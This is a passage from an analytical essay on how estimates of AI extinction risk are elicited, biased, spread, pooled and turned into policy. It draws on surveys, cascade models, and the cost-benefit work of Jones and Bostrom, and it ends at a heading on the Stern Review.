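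Expertise does not generally protect people from anchors. In an experiment that Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer published in 2000, German car mechanics and dealers valued a used car about 1,000 marks higher after hearing a high suggested price than after hearing a low one, even with the car in front of them. Forecasters of extinction have nothing comparable to inspect. In September 2024 Karger said that the Institute had not yet tried the reference examples on experts or superforecasters, and no such test appears to have been published since. People quote 3% as the AI experts' view, but the experts were answering in percentages, and nobody knows what they would have said in odds.

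### Question wording and answer options

Wording had smaller effects in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, who know the subject. In 2023 the project, led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 researchers and gave different groups different versions of a question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Another version asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. That is only one way AI advances could cause it, so the probability can't be higher, but the median answer was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

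The doubling of the median overstates the effect, since the mean rose by only a fifth. Researchers tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely 7%, so a slight shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Even so, naming a specific mechanism seems to have made the outcome more believable, or at least no less believable, although an outcome should be less likely through one mechanism than through any mechanism.

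Wording had a much larger effect on the forecasts of AI progress behind many extinction estimates. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. Researchers also tend to give later dates when asked for the probability by a fixed year than when asked for the year that matches a fixed probability. An extinction estimate for 2100 based on the occupation forecast would assume that such AI probably won't exist by then.

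The answer options also affect people's estimates. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found that 16% of their German respondents reported watching television for more than two and a half hours a day when that was the highest option, compared with 38% when the lowest option was two and a half hours or less. People seem to take the middle of a scale as normal and place themselves around it. In a 2013 survey on human extinction in four countries, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so respondents who thought the chance was one in a million could not report that estimate.

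Offering smaller options does not produce a stable answer either. In a 2017 survey of Americans, Spencer Greenberg offered 18 options, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people each answered the same wording, and their medians were 1% and 0.00001%. This is probably because many people choose something close to zero and many others choose 1% or more. If the two groups are about equal in size, a handful of respondents can determine which group the median falls in.

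### A survey before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how much people's estimates changed over one evening. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book on AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Among the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

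The survey's main question used the AI Impacts wording about extinction or severe disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. The rise in the mean, from 50.5% to 56.9%, is a better guide to the size of the change. Fifty-four people kept the same answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

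Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence also rose more than any other group's. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a trend.

Kestin and Soares interpret the shifts as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But anchoring could produce the same pattern if it works by bringing supporting arguments to mind, since people who have just recalled several arguments for a number are likely to feel surer of it. The book's title could be one such anchor, since it is close to an estimate of 100%. Some people may also have felt awkward about giving a low number straight after the talk, even anonymously. Having a second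 audience hear the same arguments from a speaker who put the risk at 5% would help separate persuasion from anchoring.

The answer options limit what we can learn from the starting level of 50%. There were seven ranges, with 40–60% in the middle and "Under 5%" at the bottom. Kestin and Soares counted "Under 5%" as 2.5%, so a person who believed the risk was 1 in 30 million would have been counted as 2.5% in the average. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. Kestin and Soares name this self-selection and the added condition about unimpeded companies as likely causes of the gap between the audience and the AI researchers, but they did not estimate how much each contributed.

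### Other biases and their likely direction

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* is the classic list of such errors. One is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Nobody remembers a human extinction, which should push estimates down. Films and news stories about hostile AI push them up, so availability probably inflates estimates for dramatic causes compared with dull ones.

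People also neglect scale. In one survey, respondents offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. Forecasters who react the same way to "nearly everyone dies" and "everyone dies" will overestimate extinction. The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors requires the death of 99.99994% of humanity. In a comment on Morris's (2023) post, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Vasco Grilo suspected that many forecasters had pictured losses of 99% to 99.99%. Even a 99.99% loss would leave about 800,000 people alive.

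Estimating each route to disaster separately tends to raise the total. Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994 that people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. A forecaster who considers engineered viruses, nuclear war and several kinds of AI failure one by one may likewise reach a higher figure than one who considers extinction as a whole. Splitting a single route into necessary steps tends to lower the estimate. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is too low if the steps tend to occur together.

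Rounding matters most for small risks. In 2018, when 395 Americans typed in a percentage chance of extinction within 50 years, 34% answered zero and 19% answered 1%, while only 5% gave an answer in between. Rounding one in a million up to 1% multiplies it by 10,000 and adds almost a percentage point. Rounding down to zero removes at most half a point, so rounding probably raises the average.

### Remedies

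A comparison scale lets people place an unfamiliar risk among familiar ones. *The Improbability Scale* scores a probability *p* as −log₁₀(*p*), so each extra point means a risk ten times smaller. Being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4, and winning a Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The public's two answers for extinction would score 1.3 and 7.2, which makes the conflict between them easy to see.

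Karger demonstrated the method on Luisa Rodriguez in their interview. She first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of about 1 in 50,000. One person's success is weak evidence that the method works, but it does show that examples don't always lower estimates.

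Researchers can test such methods on rare events for which good statistics exist. Karger said in 2024 that in early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. He didn't know whether the finding would hold. Success would show that people can express small probabilities properly, but not that they know anything about the risk from AI.

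Training may also help. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts by 6% to 11%. It used Brier scores, which square the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If an event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0004 for a forecast of 2% and almost zero for a forecast of 1 in 30 million. Because the scores barely distinguish between such forecasts, the result is little evidence that training improves estimates of very small risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where researchers know the right answer.

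Showing several formats side by side takes fewer resources. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends it for presenting risks to the public, and a survey could do the same with each respondent's own answer. Someone who typed 2% would see "1 in 50" and "more likely than dying from lightning", and could then revise the answer. There is good evidence that formats change how people perceive risks, but evidence that combining them improves extinction estimates is lacking.

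Researchers can protect an estimate from anchors in the survey by asking for it before showing any others, which also gives them a baseline. In the tournament's private first round, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters, as Rodriguez and Harris report. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The first-round estimates made it possible to see that the experts' median had halved, although Karger warns that news during the tournament may explain the change as well as persuasion does. A private first round cannot remove anchors that people bring with them. Anyone who followed the news in September 2026 had already seen Hubinger's 10%, so researchers should also ask forecasters which published estimates they remember.

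## How shared estimates spread and how they are pooled

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. This is probably the published estimate that people who study existential risk remember best. Later estimates close to it may be independent support for it, or they may be derived from it. A government that can't tell which is the case will be more confident in the estimate than it should be.

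### How one estimate becomes many

Ord's number combines the risks in a table that lists AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. He cautioned that each entry could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the total anywhere from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2. Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) that even this range seemed suspiciously narrow for such a subject.

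People tend to leave out the range when they repeat the number. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) reports that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh mentioned the 1 in 6 figure in a speech in Melbourne. The article's headline also changes Ord's "existential catastrophe" to "extinction". About four years after the book, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen. He had finished the book before the Covid pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, so anyone who still cites 1 in 6 is using an estimate that takes neither into account.

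Before Ord's book, the standard reference was an informal survey of 13 people that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran in 2008. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%. In his *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird was willing to bet that most of his readers had seen the survey's estimates, and he believed they had influenced his own change of career. He predicted that people would now rely on Ord's numbers in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years. Ord's 1 in 6 supports the survey's 19% less than an outsider might think. Ord worked at the institute that had run the survey, and the survey asked only about extinction, while his estimate covered more than that.

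People spread an estimate by citing it, and others may then defer to it, adopting it because someone else holds it without assessing the reasons. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a well-known thinker who has to estimate the risk from a new danger, such as mirror bacteria, and guesses 5%. A few colleagues read the report and later give estimates near 5%. Everyone else then notices that all the clever people say about 5%, and it becomes the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

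Estimates can also cluster when the people making them haven't influenced each other. Aird points out that most people who publish estimates of existential risk were already worried about it. If 1,000 people read about the dangers of AI and the 100 most worried take jobs in the field, a survey of the field will cover only the most worried tenth of those readers. A survey of chip executives would probably be biased in the other direction.

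### Informational cascades

Copying can mislead a group even when everyone in it reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this happens. An informational cascade occurs when someone who has watched others choose does best to copy them, regardless of their own information.

Suppose several foundations decide in turn whether to fund work on a new risk. Each has done private research that points to the right decision 75% of the time. Each can see what earlier foundations decided, but not what they found. Ann's foundation goes first and funds the work because its research is favourable. Ben's foundation goes second. If his research is also favourable, he funds the work too. If it is unfavourable, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin.

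Suppose Ann and Ben have both funded the work and Cara's research is unfavourable. Ann's favourable finding cancels Cara's, and Ben's was probably favourable, so Cara should fund the work as well. She would have done so whatever her research had shown, so Dan can't learn anything about it from her decision. Dan and everyone after him are in the same position as Cara was.

In the model, foundations with research of this quality have a 19% chance of settling on the wrong decision, and adding more foundations doesn't reduce it. If a thousand of them published their findings instead, the majority would almost never be wrong. The result is worse when the best-informed person goes first. If Ann's research is known to be even slightly better than everyone else's, Ben copies her at once, and so does everyone after him, so every decision rests on her research alone. Those who come later would be better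 off if Ann were slightly less well informed than Ben, because he would then follow his own findings and reveal them. Ord resembles Ann because he had thought about these risks for longer than almost anyone.

Published probabilities fit the model less well than funding decisions do. A footnote in the paper cites a result by In Ho Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range, such as any number between 0 and 1, behaviour generally converges on the right answer. Someone with unfavourable research can lower the estimate a little instead of copying it, so the new estimate still reflects some of their private information. But readers can only recover that information if they know how much each person deferred to others, which forecasters seldom report.

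In an invented example, one forecaster publishes 10%. Four others would each have said 1% on their own, but each in turn publishes the midpoint between 1% and the average of the estimates already in print. The five published figures are 10%, 5.5%, 4.4%, 3.8% and 3.5%, all within a factor of three of one another. Their median is 4.4%, but it would have been 1% if the four had published their own estimates.

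Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on information from only a few early people. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public evidence weaker than one person's private research can overturn a long cascade. A sudden swing in expert opinion about extinction may therefore reflect very little new evidence.

### How many forecasters a survey really has

A formula shows how much shared error costs. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, compared a group of forecasters whose errors are correlated with a smaller group whose errors are independent. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors that correlate at *r*, they are worth

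*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of an average. When errors are independent, averaging *n* forecasts divides the variance of the error by *n*. When they are correlated, each forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares, and averaging removes only the rest. At a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance is shared, so even an infinite number of forecasters could only halve it, which is what two independent forecasters would achieve. In general the limit is 1/*r*.

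| Forecasters | Worth at *r* = 0.2 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 | Worth at *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Surveying 100 people whose opinions have a fairly low correlation of 0.2 gives about as much information as five independent opinions, and surveying 900 more adds only about a fifth of an opinion. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that an extra expert whose opinion is correlated with the others' usually adds very little.

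Nobody knows the right value of *r* for extinction estimates, because measuring it would require comparing many forecasts with what happened, but other fields give a rough idea. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. In medicine, economic modelling and sports forecasting, the correlations ran from 0.76 to 0.97. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, which is correlation between forecasters' errors, since good forecasters also agree when they are right. But the causes of correlation that the paper lists, such as similar training and shared data and methods, are all present among people who estimate extinction risk. For example, forecasters who multiply the probabilities of the same list of steps to catastrophe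 will all miss whatever the list leaves out.

The formula implies that pooling AI models adds little when their errors are strongly correlated. The four models behind the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO search the same web and were trained on much of the same text, including many discussions of Ord's book. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the four are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 1.25. The models' disagreement shows that they don't simply repeat one number, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent, because four people who have all read the same mistaken report can also draw different conclusions from it.

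People may also read the models' estimates and adjust their own, and next year's models would then find the adjusted figures. The operators could measure part of this effect by running each model with and without published forecasts in its search results. Filtering the results can't remove what a model learned in training, so the test would give only a lower bound on how much published forecasts influence the models' estimates.

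### The case for deference

Deference is still often sensible. Aird wrote that merely knowing Ord's views moved his own "quite significantly" towards them, because Ord was very intelligent and had studied the subject for much longer. A newcomer who ignored Ord would be throwing information away. Pooling also has a good record. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) notes that averaging several experts' forecasts improves accuracy and makes a bad forecast less likely, though with diminishing returns. Even in a cascade, Cara makes the best choice open to her, but because she copies, the people after her never learn what she found.

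The argument is weaker for extinction than for most subjects, though. A patient can defer to a surgeon whose operations usually succeed, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Intelligence and years of study are reasonable substitutes when nothing better is available, but most of the people who disagree with Ord would cite them too.

Participants in the Persuasion Tournament seem to have deferred too little to each other, since the AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of argument. Some philosophers hold that when two people who consider each other equally good judges disagree, each should move halfway toward the other's view. If a typical AI expert (at 3%) and a typical superforecaster (at 0.38%) had done so, both would have finished at about 1.7%.

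That result doesn't rule out heavy deference earlier on. Most participants arrived with views already formed, whereas someone new to the subject has no estimate to defend. Newcomers also shifted their views the most at the Harvard talk. And people can ignore the other camp while deferring heavily within their own. If so, a policymaker who surveys both camps hears two opinions that won't converge, each repeated many times.

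### Keeping estimates independent

A private first round prevents copying as well as anchoring. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a group may do better if the first several choices stay hidden until all of them have been made. When people must speak in turn, it can help to have the best informed go last, since they are the most likely to trust their own information and break a mistaken cascade. A committee on AI risk could apply this by asking its most famous member to speak last.

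Aird's post opens with a blank spreadsheet for readers' own estimates and only then links to his database of other people's. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, Aird built the database by combining a literature review that three researchers compiled between 2017 and 2020 with estimates from elsewhere. He hoped that many different estimates would pull readers in different directions, so that their influence would partly cancel out.

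A large database of estimates makes it harder to rely on one source, but its size can make it seem to contain more independent opinions than it does. Fifty entries look like fifty separate opinions even if forty of the forecasters had read Ord's estimates before making their own. Recording which earlier estimates each forecaster had seen would let readers give less weight to estimates that repeat earlier ones.

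Forecasters can also report both what they would believe without taking account of other people's views, which Aird calls their "independent impression", and what they believe after deferring to those views. Someone might say, "My own reading of the evidence gives 1%, but so many people I respect are higher that I would act on 4%." Anyone pooling estimates should use the 1%, because the 4% already reflects other people's opinions and including it would count them again. The forecaster can still base their own decisions on the 4%. In the invented example above, four of the five forecasters would have given 1% if asked for their independent impressions.

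Stating reasons helps because readers can then see whether ten estimates rest on ten arguments or on one. In the cascade model, people who can see earlier findings as well as decisions eventually correct a mistake, since each new finding adds to the shared evidence. If private research is right 75% of the time, a thousand people who decide in turn and see only earlier decisions have an 81% chance of ending in the correct cascade. Publishing one finding of the same quality raises that to 86% on average, and publishing ten raises it to 98%. These figures assume that the published findings are independent, so ten articles that all cite Ord would not have this effect.

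None of these measures deals with selection, because a worried person's estimate reflects that worry even when it is given in private. The remedy is to ask different people. Broomell and Budescu describe a result by Robin Hogarth that adding experts who disagree with the group in new ways can be worth more than adding the most accurate individuals. This is an argument for asking epidemiologists, historians and engineers who have never written about extinction, even if each of them knows less about AI.

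### Pooling five estimates

Suppose a government has five independent estimates of the chance of extinction from AI this century: 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%. To get one number, it could take the mean, which is 4.2%, or the median, which is 0.1%. It could also take the geometric mean of the odds by converting each probability to odds (1% is 1 to 99), multiplying the five together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability, which gives about 0.12%.

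The table shows how each answer changes when the estimates do.

| Rule | The five estimates | 20% becomes 2% | 0.001% becomes one in a billion | Three more people copy the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.2% | 0.62% | 4.2% | 10.1% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.12% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.88% |

The mean is right if exactly one of the five forecasters is correct and each is equally likely to be the one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean is then 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%, a bad answer according to the article. The mean also suits cost-benefit analysis, because averaging the expected loss under each estimate gives the same result as using the average probability. Its weakness is that one forecaster can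 largely determine it. The 20% forecast contributes 4 of the mean's 4.2 percentage points, and without it the mean would be 0.28%.

The geometric mean of odds treats every estimate as evidence, including very low ones. It assumes that a forecaster who says one in a billion knows something that justifies such confidence, so it works poorly when that forecaster is merely overconfident. A single estimate of exactly zero, such as Jensen Huang's, makes the pooled estimate zero regardless of the others.

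Defenders of the geometric mean point out that it gives the same result whether the government pools the estimates before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose all five forecasters agree that new evidence multiplies the odds of extinction by ten. The geometric mean gives 1.2% in either order, while the mean gives 31% if the government pools first and 16% if it pools afterwards. The statistician Christian Genest showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, only rules of the geometric kind avoid this inconsistency. Supporters of the mean can reply that the evidence should also change how much the government trusts each forecaster. The one who said 20% had considered such evidence more likely than the others had, and so deserves more weight once it appears. With the weights adjusted this way, the mean gives 31% in either order.

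The median is a reasonable choice if extreme estimates are as likely to reflect mistakes as knowledge. It doesn't depend on how far away those estimates are, so a typing error or a joke answer barely affects it. The Forecasting Research Institute uses medians for its headline results. But a well-founded warning from a minority also barely affects the median, and using it doesn't protect against copying. In the table, three people who repeat the 20% estimate raise the median by a factor of 105 without adding any information.

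In tests on ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds has been slightly more accurate than the mean or the median. Ville Satopää and colleagues found it the most accurate of the three in 2014, using 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters. On some 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than changing the pooling rule did. These tests are little help in choosing a rule for extinction estimates, because Brier scores are too coarse for such small probabilities.

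No rule that uses only the numbers can be right in every case. Suppose 2% of patients with a certain symptom have a disease. Two doctors each run a different, independent test on the same patient, and each concludes that the chance is now 20%. Each test multiplied the odds by about 12, so together they raise the chance to about 75%, but all three rules pool the two estimates into 20%. That answer would be correct if both doctors had read the same test result. The government therefore needs to know what its five forecasters based their estimates on to choose a rule sensibly.

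With a world population of 8.2 billion, the same five estimates imply about 346 million expected deaths if pooled by the mean, about 10 million by the geometric mean and about 8 million by the median. A government that has decided to restrict AI whenever the risk exceeds 1% would act if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other two rules. An official who picks the rule after seeing the estimates can in effect pick the policy, so the government should choose the rule and publish its reasons before the estimates come in. It should also publish all five estimates, because a reader who sees only 4.2% can't know that four of the five forecasters put the risk at 1% or less.

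## How a probability is turned into a policy conclusion

Pooling forecasts gives a government only a probability, whichever rule it uses. To turn that probability into a policy, analysts usually compare the expected loss of each option, which is its cost plus the probability of disaster times the damage, as in the example of the town below a dam. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires several inputs that no forecaster can supply.

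### The formula

Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A policy costs *c* and removes a share *r* of the risk. Without the policy, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The policy is worth its cost if adopting it gives the smaller expected loss, which simplifies to

*c* < *p* × *r* × *L*

A policy is worth adopting if it costs less than the risk level multiplied by the share of the risk it removes and by the loss. If the reservoir's chance of failure is 1 in 10, this product is 0.1 × 0.9 × £2,000 million = £180 million, far more than the £3 million cost of lowering the reservoir. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the product is only £180,000, and the town should not lower the reservoir.

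A tenfold error in *p*, *r* or *L* changes the right-hand side by a factor of ten, but forecasters supply only *p*. Estimating *r* takes knowledge of the policy, and there is very little evidence about how much any policy would reduce the risk from AI. Putting a number on *L* means deciding what a life is worth in money, whether to count people not yet born, and how much a loss in fifty years matters compared with one today.

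### How much to spend on reducing AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. Such values reflect what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

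If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He admits nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

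The $100,000 is *p* times *L*. That would be the right amount to spend on a policy that was certain to remove the whole risk, but no such policy is available. Jones therefore adds two assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In his central case, unlimited spending could remove only half of a 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that, lowering the risk to 0.75%. He also assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years.

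Society should spend something if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of expected life. Jones approximates this condition as

*ξ* × *T* × WTP > 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. An average American's remaining life ten years from now is worth about 120 times a year's consumption, after some discounting. If the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, WTP is therefore 0.6. The left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar is worth spending. Each further dollar reduces the risk by less, and the optimal amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. That is about five times the share of GDP that the United States spends on defence, and it would lower the risk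 from 1% to 0.67%.

A fivefold cut in one input reduces the best amount to spend from 15.8% of GDP to zero. If unlimited spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the left-hand side falls from 3 to 0.6 and no spending is worthwhile. The same happens if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, or if the initial risk is 0.2%. Informed people could easily disagree by a factor of five about any of these inputs, and nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes.

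To account for this uncertainty, Jones solved the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, *ξ* from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Every value in each range was equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP.

That average describes few of the individual results. The best amount was zero in 33.1% of the draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so hardly any fell in between. Among the draws where spending made sense, the average was about 12% of GDP. A government also has to choose one budget before it knows which draw is closest to the truth, and the average of the best budgets is not necessarily the best single budget. Jones concludes more modestly that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases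 he considered. In slides from August 2025, he describes spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year, as straightforward to justify.

None of this gives any weight to future generations, which Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley see as an advantage in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. Longtermists, who think the interests of people in the far future should count heavily, often argue for preventing catastrophes for the sake of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so a democratic government can't use it as a guide. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do.

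### How much risk to accept for faster growth

The spending model assumes that powerful AI will arrive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) earlier considered whether people should use it at all. In that paper's simple model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it is used. People can stop using it at any time and keep the wealth they have gained.

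Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to the average American. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of extinction, which is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from additional consumption. How long AI remains worth the risk therefore depends on how quickly the ratio rises.

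The policy conclusion depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with a curvature of 3, a quarter as much. Jones got very different results by changing only this number.

| Curvature | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
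|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones's slides give the limit for a one-time gamble as 33% with a curvature of 1 and 2% or less with a curvature of 2 or 3.

The drop is so steep because well-being has an upper limit when the curvature is above 1. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, if present well-being is 6 units, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, so nobody with those preferences should accept more than a 1-in-7 chance of death for any amount of money. With a curvature of 1, well-being has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune can compensate for almost any risk.

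Economists regularly use all three values. Evidence on how much risk people accept with their own money can inform the choice among them, but applying that evidence to a gamble with everyone's life is an ethical decision. Using a single value also hides differences between people. Jones points out that people with very low incomes have more to gain from growth and might accept risks that the rich would refuse.

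People would accept more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. According to Jones's slides, people with a curvature of 3 would accept a 25% risk if AI also halved death rates. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and people in the model don't care whether they die of cancer or because of AI.

### When to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) measures gains and losses in years of life instead of dollars. It adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

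Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

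The 97% limit also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year of life worth about 3% less than the one before. Putting that rate into his formula lowers the limit to about 44%, even if the assumptions about AI and medicine stay the same.

Bostrom's richer models include the option of delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk, as well as launching now or never. The drawback of waiting is that about 170,000 people die every day. The table shows the best delay if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The last column also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and that additional years are worth somewhat less to people who already have many.

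| Risk if launched today | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, better life, diminishing value of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 12.5 years |

These delays are far from the immediate launch that the 97% figure seems to support, but they still leave a lot of risk. Under the last column's assumptions, a risk that starts at 50% is still about 21% on the best launch date. Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety research goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to test. In that case, it is often best to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

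Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In a reply to a reader on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that saying the simple model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable would risk being "highly misleading". The model shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions. But the misreading is understandable, because his own table of these risk limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

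The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, found the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is adopting the person-affecting view a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone objected. Bostrom has told critics that he does not regard the view as the whole of ethics, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a better theory. That is a reasonable defence of a philosophy paper, but it is less reassuring if policymakers take the results literally, as Häggström fears.

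Häggström also objects that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. Many people care about future generations, and he expects the average person would find it an absurd question whether to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He offers no survey to support this. Another reader of the LessWrong version tested how much such preferences would matter by rerunning Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell by about two thirds, from about 19% to 6%.

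Häggström's remaining objection is about consent, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but a surgical patient decides for themselves. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Improving the model could not answer this objection, because a gain in life expectancy doesn't give a company permission to risk other people's lives. Delay raises a consent problem too, because the people who would die waiting for a cure have not agreed to wait.

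### The Stern Review and the discount rate

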